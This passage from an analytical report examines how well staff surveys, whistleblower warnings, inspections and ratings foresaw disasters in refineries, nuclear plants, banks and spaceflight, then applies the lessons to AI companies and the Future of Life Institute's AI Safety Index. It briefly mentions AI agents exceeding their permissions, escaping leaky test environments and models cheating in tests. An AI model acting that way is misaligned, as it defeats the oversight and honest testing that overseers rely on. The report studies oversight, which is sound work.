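| Time before the disaster | About three months | About five weeks |
| People covered | 1,080 employees surveyed and 112 interviewed | Hundreds of Transocean staff, onshore and on four rigs |
| Overall view of the site | "Exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" | "Relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management" |
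| Fear of speaking up | Many employees felt blamed when they were hurt | 46% of crew members surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting danger |
| Staffing | Understaffing was a major cause of accidents | 15% thought there were not always enough people to work safely |

The Transocean survey contained warning signs, but they are easier to see in hindsight. According to Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010), almost everyone on the rig felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action if the problem was within the rig's immediate control. A company that read only the survey's overall conclusion would have had little reason to stop work.

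That last condition mattered because many of the decisions that led to the blowout involved other companies. BP was in charge of the well. Halliburton supplied cement that had repeatedly failed its own laboratory tests, and its managers onshore let the job continue. A survey of Transocean's crew could not measure how safely BP and Halliburton were behaving. The reviewers also thought it highly likely that front-line crews believed they knew all the hazards when they did not, and crews cannot report hazards they do not recognise.

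At Texas City, the refinery's leaders accepted the findings and presented them to senior BP executives in February 2005, along with the site's poor record of finishing safety tasks. But on 17 March, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever", again giving more weight to injury rates than to the evidence about the plant.

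We cannot tell from two disasters how often an alarming survey is a false alarm, but there is some evidence that similar conditions were common elsewhere. HR Specialist's *Survey says half of refineries as dangerous as BP Texas City* describes a poll of union leaders at 51 American refineries, which found that conditions like those at Texas City were widespread. Most of those refineries did not go on to have a comparable explosion. The union leaders answered after the disaster, though, and may have had it in mind. In 2009, British inspectors visited four of Transocean's rigs in the North Sea. Their leaked report, according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*, praised the company's training and communication but criticised a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance". None of those rigs had a disaster like Deepwater Horizon's, although the report on them sounds worse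 than the Lloyd's Register review of Deepwater Horizon.

### Staff warnings and false alarms

Individual warnings can be much more specific than a survey. In February 2005, the manager responsible for safety at the Texas City refinery wrote that they believed the site was "on the verge of something bigger happening". A business plan dated 15 March, eight days before the explosion there, listed the risk that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

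The forecast was correct, but the refinery's history already suggested that a death was likely. Twenty-three workers had died there in the previous 30 years. If each had died in a separate accident at a random time, the chance of at least one death in the next 12 to 18 months would have been between 54% and 68%. The true figure was lower because some accidents killed more than one person, but three people had died in 2004 alone. The staff therefore contributed most by describing what was wrong, including poor inspection of critical instruments and gaps in operators' competence. Managers could have checked those claims without waiting to see whether anyone died.

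A warning can prove correct because the fault it describes exists or because the accident it predicts happens. An employee who reports a broken alarm can be right even if the plant never has an accident, since someone may repair the alarm or another control may work. The share of warnings that investigators confirm therefore shows how accurately employees report faults, not how well their warnings predict accidents.

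Every nuclear plant site in Morrow and colleagues' study had at least one allegation made to the NRC in 2010, and none had a reactor accident. Treating a single allegation as a warning of an accident would therefore have produced a false alarm at every site, and it could not have shown which plant was most dangerous. An unusually high number of allegations might be more informative, as the average was six and one site had 66.

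Raw counts of staff warnings need adjusting for the size of the workforce. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 publicly accuses their company of recklessness each year, regardless of how safe it is. A company with 5,000 employees would have a 99% chance of at least one accusation in a given year, while a company with 200 would have an 18% chance.

Even the rate of allegations can be ambiguous. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* (2006), a study for the NRC, describes a healthy workplace as one where employees feel free to take safety concerns to both their managers and the regulator. By that definition, allegations could be a sign of confidence, but they could also mean that staff have given up on their managers. Morrow and colleagues' results support the second explanation for nuclear plants, since sites with lower survey scores had more allegations the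 next year. The correlation was strongest (−0.48) for statements about whether colleagues question what they see and report problems promptly.

### When silence is a bad sign

An absence of warnings from staff is reassuring only if they would have reported problems. In the five years before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, liquid in the tower involved rose above the range of its gauge in more than three quarters of start-ups, but operators did not report this, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB). The system that released the vapour had also been involved in eight earlier incidents. BP had no record of three of them in any database and had investigated only two as safety incidents.

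Fear was one reason employees did not report problems. After a fire at the refinery in 2004, BP's investigators concluded that "bad news is not encouraged" and that incentives might lead people to hide mistakes. Employees probably also thought that reporting was futile, because by the end of that year the site had completed only 33% of the actions that its incident investigations called for. Payne and colleagues point out that punishment can be informal. Coworkers may shun a person who raises a concern, or managers may give them extra work.

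Silence from staff is weaker evidence of safety when they are afraid to speak. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company has a serious hidden danger. If staff speak freely, someone gives a warning at 80% of companies with such a danger and at 20% of those without. If staff are afraid, these figures fall to 20% and 5%. When no one gives a warning, the chance of a hidden danger drops to about 3% if staff speak freely, but only to about 9% if they are afraid.

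| | Risk after a warning | Risk after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff speak freely | 31% | 3% |
| Staff are afraid | 31% | 9% |

A warning is equally informative at the open company and the fearful one, because fear reduces true and false warnings by the same proportion. Silence is strong evidence against danger at the open company but very weak evidence at the fearful one. In practice, a warning from a fearful workplace may deserve more weight, because people who expect punishment may speak only when they are very sure.

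This suggests using surveys and warnings together. Managers can use an anonymous survey to ask staff whether they would report a danger and whether they expect anyone to act on it. If most say yes, a low number of warnings is mildly good news. If nearly half think their colleagues fear reprisals, as on Transocean's rigs, managers should give little weight to a month with few warnings.

### Surveys and warnings at AI companies

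An AI company could run a similar survey without its competitors. All 62 sites in Payne and colleagues' study belonged to one manufacturer, so they shared senior managers and definitions of an incident. A developer with dozens of teams could compare each team's answers with its later failures, such as agents that exceeded their permissions. That would provide more data than comparing nine companies, though it could not reveal a weakness that every team shared.

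The manufacturing results suggest that surveys should ask about things staff can see directly. An engineer probably knows whether alerts go unanswered for weeks or whether a fix requested in March is still unfinished in June, but may not know whether the company's board takes catastrophic risk seriously. Publishing the scores would change them, because employees who own shares in the company would have a financial reason to rate it generously.

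Staff at both Uber and OpenAI raised concerns before those companies' AI systems failed. To estimate how often such warnings are false alarms, researchers would need records of employees' concerns at all the main developers, but most of these concerns are never disclosed outside the company.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI could help create records of staff warnings. It forbids developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, whether to the authorities or to a manager with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. These protections apply to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who notices a model behaving dangerously does not have the same protection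 under this part of the law, so a company could receive no reports even when some employees know that something is wrong.

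## How well inspectors, raters and experts have foreseen failures

Outside judgements of safety include a restaurant inspector's checklist, a bank supervisor's single rating of a whole bank, and an engineer's warning that a particular part will break. These judgements have a mixed record of foreseeing failures. Supervisors gave bad ratings to most American banks that failed within the following year, but the nuclear regulator gave good marks to a plant while acid was eating through the lid of its reactor. Such judgements are evidence of foresight only if someone recorded them before the failure.

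### Restaurant checklists

Health inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding county score restaurants out of 100. *Results of routine restaurant inspections can predict outbreaks of foodborne illness* (Irwin, Ballard and colleagues, 1989) compared 28 restaurants that had an outbreak between January 1986 and March 1987 with 56 that had none, matched by health district and inspection date. At the last routine inspection before the outbreak, the outbreak restaurants averaged 83.8 and the others 90.9. Restaurants with poor scores were five times as likely to have an outbreak. Restaurants that broke the rules on keeping risky food at a safe temperature were ten times as likely to have one.

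Most restaurants with poor inspection scores would have no outbreak in a given year, even if their risk were five times that of other restaurants. Suppose that 5 in 1,000 restaurants have an outbreak each year, and that 200 of the 1,000 have poor scores. About 3 of the 5 outbreaks would happen among those 200, and the other 197 would have none.

In a much larger set of records from Tennessee, restaurants that caused outbreaks had not scored significantly lower beforehand. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) analysed 167,574 routine inspections of 29,008 restaurants from 1993 to 2000. Scores were available for 49 restaurants that caused outbreaks between 1999 and 2002, and these averaged 81.2 at the last inspection before the outbreak, against 82.2 for all inspections. A gap as wide as Seattle's would probably have shown up in a sample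 of 49.

One explanation is that Tennessee scores depended heavily on the inspector. Among inspectors with at least 100 inspections, average scores ranged from 69 to 92. That 23-point spread is about three times the gap that Irwin and colleagues found between outbreak restaurants and the rest. They probably removed some of the differences between inspectors by matching restaurants within a district, whereas the Tennessee comparison left them in.

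The total score also combined trivial faults with dangerous ones, so a restaurant with many small faults could score worse than one with a single dangerous fault. None of the 12 violations that Tennessee inspectors cited most often was a critical food safety hazard, and most concerned things like dirty floors and walls. Of the inspections with a score above 80, 44% included at least one critical violation, while 1,698 inspections with a score between 60 and 80 included none.

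In both Seattle and Tennessee, individual inspection items predicted outbreaks better than the total score did. Temperature control was the best predictor in Seattle. In Tennessee, inspectors had more often cited the outbreak restaurants for poor hygiene or badly stored toxic products, although Jones and colleagues caution that there were too few outbreaks to conclude much. *Restaurant inspection data could help prevent foodborne illness and outbreaks* (McDill, 2026) describes a University of Minnesota review, which found that across several studies, outbreak restaurants were more likely to have earlier violations involving sanitation, handwashing and cross-contamination.

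Inspections can also prevent the failures they would otherwise have predicted. Tennessee restaurants that scored below 60 gained an average of 16 points by the next routine inspection. Some of that gain was probably regression to the mean, but some owners must have cleaned their kitchens. If a bad score leads to a cleanup that prevents an outbreak, a researcher will count the score as a false alarm.

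### Hospital accreditation

American hospitals can pay an independent body, usually the Joint Commission, to inspect and accredit them, or have a state agency inspect them instead. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspections. It used records of more than 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 or over, and adjusted for differences in the patients' health and the hospitals' size, location and type.

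| Result | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their experience, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings met the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance, and patients rated the hospitals without accreditation higher. Patients would have gained very little by choosing an accredited hospital.

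The study was an imperfect test of prediction because some hospitals were inspected after the deaths it counted. The deaths occurred in 2014, while the inspections ran from 2014 to 2017. Lam and colleagues repeated the analysis with hospitals accredited in 2014 and patients treated in 2015, and their conclusion did not change. The comparison hospitals had also passed an inspection, but of a different kind. A US government summary of the study suggests that the two kinds of inspection may have become so similar that they work about equally well, which would explain the result without implying that inspection is useless.

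Defenders of accreditation objected to the choice of outcomes. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, argued that researchers should measure what accreditation is designed to improve, and cited a tally of about 170 articles, only 4 of them negative. That is a reasonable way to test whether accreditation achieves its own aims, but someone who wants to know which hospital is dangerous needs data on deaths.

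The evidence is also better for detailed results than for the certificate. The review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* found 24 studies of patients' outcomes; 15 reported a benefit and 5 reported none. Some of the 24 found lower death rates at hospitals that complied with more of the standards. Three quarters of the hospitals in Lam and colleagues' study were accredited, so the certificate alone could hardly have identified the worst few.

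### Supervisors' ratings of banks

Bank supervisors have a better record of foreseeing failures, at least over short periods. American examiners spend about a month on a typical examination, then rate the bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). The rating, known as CAMELS, combines their views of the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations from 2000 to 2023, covering around 10,000 banks, of which around 550 failed.

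| Supervisors' rating | All banks | Banks within five years of failure | Banks within a year of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 89% | 52% | 7% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 or 5 | 3% | 37% | 87% |

In the year before failure, supervisors had given nearly nine in ten failing banks one of the two worst ratings, which they rarely gave to other banks. Surprises such as Silicon Valley Bank, which had a rating of 2 when it failed in March 2023, were unusual. Correia and colleagues calculate that a model based on the ratings can identify about 75% of failures a year ahead while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of other banks. Its likelihood ratio is therefore at least 75, far higher than for any staff survey. But only about 0.3% of banks fail in a given year, so only around 18% of flagged banks would fail within the year.

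The ratings are much less useful for predicting trouble far in advance. In slides with the same title, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) compared the ratings with simple financial figures, such as a bank's capital, funding sources and loan growth. The table shows the chance that each method ranks a randomly chosen failing bank as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, which would be 0.50 for random guessing.

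| Information used | Failure within a year | Failure four to five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' ratings | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Financial figures | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Four years ahead, the supervisors' opinions added almost nothing to the accounts. Correia and colleagues describe the ratings as "reactive, rather than proactive".

Tomy (2026), an accounting researcher who responded to the slides, called prediction a year ahead "a low bar". Simple formulas based on company accounts have long predicted bankruptcy a year ahead with about 95% accuracy. She also suggested that supervisors may protect their reputations by giving a rating of 5 only once failure is obvious. The figures fit her objection fairly well, since the ratings outperformed the accounts by only 0.02 at one year.

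Supervisors' success at predicting bank failures is even harder to judge because they help decide which banks fail, and so can make their own predictions come true. They can force a bank to admit its losses, and most failures happen because supervisors close the bank. When the 2008 financial crisis began, some banks happened to have federal examiners instead of the more lenient state ones. Correia and colleagues estimate that stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failure by 3.2 percentage points, when the average chance was 3.4%.

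Ratings also go out of date. *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995) tested how well the ratings of 9,880 banks at the end of 1987 predicted failures between April 1988 and March 1990. It compared the ratings with a statistical model fitted to earlier failures using only public accounts. Among banks with ratings from the latest quarter, the worst-rated tenth included 89% of the later failures, and the tenth that the model ranked worst included 87%. Among banks whose ratings rested on figures from 1986 or earlier, the shares were 59% for the ratings and 95% for the model. Cole and Gunther concluded that the model was usually the better guide once a rating was more than two quarters old.

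Inspectors are still needed, because the model depends on banks reporting honestly. Banks often correct their figures just after an examination. Correia and colleagues found that such corrections can account for up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years. Without inspectors, the public figures would have looked healthier and the model would have missed more failures.

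### Predicting data breaches from outside

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) used 258 measurements that anyone could make over the internet to predict which organisations would suffer a cyber security incident. Some were signs of a badly managed network, such as misconfigured servers. Others recorded spam, phishing and other malicious traffic coming from the organisation's computers. They took more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from 2013 and 2014, trained a program on some of them and tested it on later ones. The program identified 90% of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of those that did not.

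This result is encouraging for anyone who has to judge a company from outside, because the program is nine times as likely to flag an organisation that reports an incident as one that doesn't (a likelihood ratio of 9). False alarms would still be common. If 10 organisations in 1,000 reported an incident each year, the program would flag 9 of them, along with 99 that reported none.

Two features of the data may make the program look more accurate than it is. Spam from a company's network can mean that criminals already control some of its machines, in which case the program is partly detecting a break-in, not predicting one. The test also counted only incidents that became public. Large organisations have more computers to attack and attract more press coverage, so a program could score well partly by identifying large organisations. The bad configurations are the more interesting sign, because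 a careless network manager probably neglects other things that outsiders cannot see.

### The good ratings of a corroding reactor

In March 2002, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

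According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, the NRC considered Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer during the years when the corrosion was probably growing. In April 2000 the regulator adopted a system that combined inspectors' findings with figures reported by the company and coded the results green, white, yellow or red. Davis-Besse received only green ratings until the corrosion was discovered. Lochbaum's *Rapid Regulator Response* (2016) reports that in April 2002 the NRC announced that the plant was among the country's top performers on the same day that it reported how badly the corrosion had reduced the safety margins.

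The NRC's own inspectors, two of whom worked at the plant full time, had access to several signs:

| Sign | What had been normal | What changed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained leakage of cooling water | About 0.06 gallons a minute or less | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, even after a repair in 1999 | The limit was 1 gallon a minute, so the NRC did not pursue it |
| Boric acid on the air coolers | They seldom needed cleaning | Staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 | Cleaning became routine maintenance |
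| Filters on the radiation monitors | Staff changed them monthly | They clogged hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002, and contained rust | Inspectors called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel" |
| Rust and boric acid on the lid itself | | A company report in 2000 included photographs | Inspectors assumed that the company would clean the lid |

GAO's account suggests several reasons why the rating system missed all this. The system compared each reading with a fixed limit, so a leak that had grown to between two and a half and four times its old level still passed. From 2000, inspectors could include only issues of more than minor significance in their reports, so the clues no longer appeared there even as they accumulated. The company also recorded the lid as cleaned when staff had not finished cleaning it.

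The good rating made the problem harder to find. The NRC inspected good performers less often and spent less time discussing them, and its regional office was concentrating on plants with worse reputations. The NRC therefore gathered less of the evidence that might have revealed safety problems at a plant with a good rating.

The on-site inspectors did not know what rust and boric acid on the lid could mean, although others at the NRC did. The agency had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and an industry study had found that it could corrode up to four inches of steel a year. But the inspectors saw no reason to alert a specialist, and the regional inspector who oversaw the work on the lid in 2000 was unaware of the agency's notices about boric acid corrosion.

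Specialists who asked a narrower question did much better. In spring 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the same kind of tube. The NRC and the industry then ranked 69 similar reactors by how likely they were to have cracks, based mainly on how long and how hot they had run. Davis-Besse ranked seventh. Lochbaum reports that nine of the top twelve had cracked tubes, and that eight of those nine had leaks.

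That success is smaller than it sounds, because GAO's figures show that cracks had already been found at five reactors when the ranking was made. Another seven reactors made up the group most at risk. If these are Lochbaum's twelve, the ranking correctly predicted cracks at four of the other seven. It was still a far better guide than a row of green marks, because the NRC could use it to see exactly where to look.

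The NRC then failed to act on it in time. It wanted the reactors most at risk shut down and inspected by the end of 2001, and it drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse. FirstEnergy asked to wait until a shutdown planned for the end of March, and the two sides settled on mid-February. To justify the delay, the NRC relied on a risk estimate that GAO's consultants thought too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepted.

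After the discovery, an NRC task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two. GAO complained that the agency still had no plan for detecting early signs of deteriorating safety. The NRC replied that watching a company that closely would amount to helping manage its plant.

### Two expert warnings that came true

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In an appendix to its 1986 report, he wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

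The space shuttles flew 135 times before NASA retired them in 2011. Two were lost, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about one in every 68 flights. Feynman heard some of the engineers' estimates only after Challenger broke up, so the 110 flights that followed are a fairer test. If the engineers' estimate of about 1 loss in 100 flights was right, there was a 67% chance of losing at least one more shuttle. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right, the chance was about 1 in 900. NASA had also redesigned the boosters by then, which probably made the later flights safer than those the engineers had in mind.

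Feynman also explained that one of the more pessimistic estimates came from a safety officer, who had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. The officer thought great care might reduce the rate to a little under 1 in 100. Because he relied on the past failure rate, he did not have to guess what would go wrong. His overall estimate held up well, even though Columbia was lost because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch, a different fault from the one that destroyed Challenger.

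Experts gave specific warnings about the Titan submersible years before it failed. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, wrote a report on the vessel, which was meant to carry paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. He warned that nobody had scanned the carbon-fibre hull for hidden flaws, which repeated dives could make worse. He also objected that the window's maker would certify it only to 1,300 metres, about a third of the depth of the wreck. OceanGate dismissed him. That March, more than three dozen people from the submersible industry and related fields signed a letter to the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush. It warned that his experimental approach could lead to outcomes ranging from minor to catastrophic, and urged him to have the vessel independently tested. Titan imploded on 18 June 2023, killing Rush and four others.

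Both documents existed five years before the disaster, so the warnings were not made in hindsight. But they did not forecast the failure precisely, because they came before the hull that failed was built. OceanGate discovered a crack in the first hull in 2019 and replaced it with a second hull of the same material. The second hull made several successful trips to the Titanic before it failed.

As with other warnings that people look up after a disaster, the number of false alarms is unknown. Few people keep or publish warning letters about vessels that dived safely until they were retired. If experts had written similar letters about 20 vessels and only Titan had imploded, a letter would have meant a 5% chance of disaster.

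The shuttle estimates are easier to check because the engineers gave a number. An estimate of 1 in 100 applies to every flight, including the 133 that returned safely, and would have looked too pessimistic if NASA had flown 1,000 times without a loss. A warning that something could end in catastrophe is compatible with any outcome. Experts who want others to be able to test their judgement should state a probability and a date.

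Lochridge's warning was worth acting on even without a record of how often submersible experts are right. A 5% chance of killing everyone aboard would be far too high for a passenger vessel, and Rush could have checked the warning with a scan of the hull, which would have cost little by comparison.

### When judgement can be trusted, and whether AI qualifies

The more successful judges usually had many similar cases to compare. Bank supervisors had thousands of banks, Liu and colleagues had thousands of networks, and the rocket safety officer had nearly 2,900 flights. NASA's managers were estimating the reliability of a new vehicle that had flown very few times, and their figure was wrong by a factor of more than 1,000.

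Bank supervisors also found out how their judgements had turned out. Hundreds of banks failed during the period that Correia and colleagues studied, so supervisors could learn the signs of a failing bank. Tennessee employed about 145 restaurant inspectors, but the researchers had only 49 outbreaks to study over about four years. Most inspectors probably never learned that a restaurant they had just scored later caused an outbreak, so they had little chance to discover which faults mattered.

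Finally, looking directly at the hazard helped. Food at the wrong temperature lets bacteria grow, whereas a dirty ceiling is at best a sign that the cooks are careless. At Davis-Besse, the colour codes depended on inspection results and performance figures, which did not reveal the acid on the lid. But seeing the hazard was not enough there, because the people nearest the lid did not understand what the rust might mean.

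These conditions come from a handful of cases in very different industries, so they are only a plausible pattern. Bank supervisors had all of these advantages and could also close the banks they rated, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Ratings of whole AI companies do not meet the first condition. There are about nine companies to compare, against some 10,000 banks, so nobody can yet learn to recognise which AI company will have a disaster. The prospects are better within a single company, which may run hundreds of thousands of tests and use agents in many different settings. A reviewer could learn to recognise which test environments an agent is likely to escape from.

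A reviewer inside the company who recorded, before each batch of tests, which environments they expected to prove leaky could check the answers within days. After a few hundred predictions, there would be enough data to measure the reviewer's accuracy. People outside the company rarely get that chance, because most failures of this kind stay private. Nobody gets feedback on predictions about the most serious dangers, such as a permanent loss of human control.

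Staff and auditors can see hazards directly because they can examine an agent's permissions and read its logs, while expert panels that grade companies from published documents mostly cannot. But the Davis-Besse case suggests that access helps only people who know what to look for. The NRC had more than 20 years of knowledge about boric acid and still failed to get that knowledge to the right people. In AI, much of the equivalent knowledge does not exist yet.

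Ratings of AI companies may also go out of date faster than ratings of banks. A typical failing bank loses its capital over about five years, which gives supervisors time to notice and downgrade it. An AI company's rating may be out of date as soon as the company releases its next model.

Narrow technical warnings suffer less from these problems. If an engineer reports that a particular test environment can reach the open internet, someone can check the same afternoon. The company can then close any gap they find, and a false alarm wastes a few hours.

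## Scorecards of AI companies' safety practices

A scorecard is an outside body's published rating of several companies' safety practices. Anyone can read one, whereas few people outside an AI company can inspect its test environments. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, one of the broadest scorecards, gave no company better than a C+ in 2026. Its ranking roughly matches how often the companies' newer models cheat in tests. However, its reviewers can grade only what they can see, and a company's single grade covers models that behave very differently.

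### How the institute makes its index

The Future of Life Institute first chose nine companies for its Summer 2026 edition, using a public ranking of AI models from 11 April 2026, evidence of continued investment, and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia should each have at least one company. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China; and Mistral from France.

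The institute then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks; past incidents; military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company's published rules identify, analyse, treat and govern risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling far more capable AI; monitoring of models used inside the company |
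| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure; protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Reporting of incidents; voluntary agreements signed; positions on regulation |

Most of the evidence came from public documents, such as system cards, research papers and news reports, up to 3 June 2026. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, and the other four did not. Answering counts in a company's favour because participation is one of the information-sharing indicators.

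Seven outside experts on AI and its governance reviewed the evidence. Each graded only the domains in their own field, giving every company a letter from A to F. The standards were absolute, so all the companies could pass or all could fail. Reviewers did not grade the indicators separately or follow fixed weights, so when grading risk assessment, one could give the most weight to outside testing and another to how hard the company had tried to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

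Finally, the institute converted the letter grades into numbers, from 4 for an A down to 0 for an F, with a plus or minus adding or subtracting about 0.3. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains. Since the domains count equally, the four governance indicators together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing.

### The grades and how they have changed

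The table compares the latest scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The Summer 2026 edition was still the newest on the institute's home page in early December 2026.

| Company | Winter 2025 score (rank) | Summer 2026 score (rank) | Summer 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (1) | 2.66 (1) | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (2) | 2.28 (2) | C |
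| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (3) | 2.01 (3) | C |
| Meta | 1.10 (6) | 1.32 (4) | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (5) | 0.88 (5) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (8) | 0.87 (6) | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 (4) | 0.65 (7) | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (7) | 0.47 (8) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (9) | F |

Anthropic also led the first edition, in 2024, with a C. The other five companies received a D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

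Some of the recent changes are too small to mean much. OpenAI lost 0.03 points and dropped from a C+ to a C, because a C+ starts at 2.3. (The text of the 2026 report still gives it a C+.) Alibaba Cloud rose two places although its score fell. In Winter 2025 only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, so a slight change in the reviewers' opinions could reorder that group. The institute has also added two indicators and a new reviewer since then.

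xAI's fall of 0.52 points is harder to dismiss, but it may partly reflect missing information. On the published letter grades, about three quarters of the fall came from governance and information sharing. xAI had answered the institute's survey for the previous edition but did not answer this one, and 16 of the questions concern whistleblowing, which falls under governance. Reviewers did have other complaints, including "gaping holes" in xAI's testing for dangerous capabilities. An outsider can't tell how much of the drop came from worse practices and how much from the unanswered survey.

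### Weaker promises to pause

A promise to stop developing a model that becomes too dangerous is one of the strongest commitments a safety framework can contain. According to the Future of Life Institute, four companies have weakened or abandoned such promises. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta also retreated from its own.

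Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support having the option to slow or pause development, but they would do so only if several well-funded companies, including some in the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary safety system that is weakening before governments have built a lasting replacement.

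A reasonable argument for these conditions is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. Still, loosening a safety rule because of competitors fits the pattern of normalization of deviance. This warning sign is one of the easier ones to record because outsiders can date the change by comparing versions of a public document.

The weakening of pause commitments is much less useful for telling companies apart. All three top-ranked companies weakened theirs, so this cannot show which of them is most likely to have an accident. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no published safety framework, so they have no pause commitment in one to weaken. A researcher who counted weakened commitments would rate these four as safer than Anthropic, which made a commitment and then weakened it.

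The index's grades barely reflect the change. Between the two editions, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. Reviewers praised Anthropic's framework for its detailed definitions and thresholds, and for outside checks on whether the company follows its procedures. When a reviewer gives a whole framework one grade, improvements like these can outweigh the loss of a promise to stop.

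### Other scorecards

The institute's report also describes several other efforts to rate AI companies. SaferAI, a non-profit research group, rates only the companies' published safety frameworks, based on how well they identify risks, set measurable limits, plan safeguards and assign responsibility. It last updated its ratings in July 2026.

AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what leading companies do to prevent catastrophes. His other site, AI Safety Claims, tracks what companies say about the safety of their models. As of July 2026, neither site had changed since September 2025, so their assessments are probably a poor guide to present danger.

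The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is narrower than the other scorecards because it measures only how much developers disclose about their models. Early editions appeared in October 2023 and May 2024. A high score is evidence of openness, but a company could openly describe a dangerous practice.

Some of these scorecards share material, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent scorecards. The institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used evidence SaferAI had collected, although the institute's own reviewers chose the grades. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for part of the existential safety domain. If SaferAI overlooked a loophole in a company's framework, the institute's reviewers might well overlook it too.

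### How much of a grade is disclosure

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. A simple check is to drop the information-sharing domain and see whether the ranking changes. The institute publishes only letter grades for each domain, so the last two columns below show averages calculated by converting those grades back into numbers.

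| Company | Published score | Average of all six letters | Average without information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.40 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.80 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

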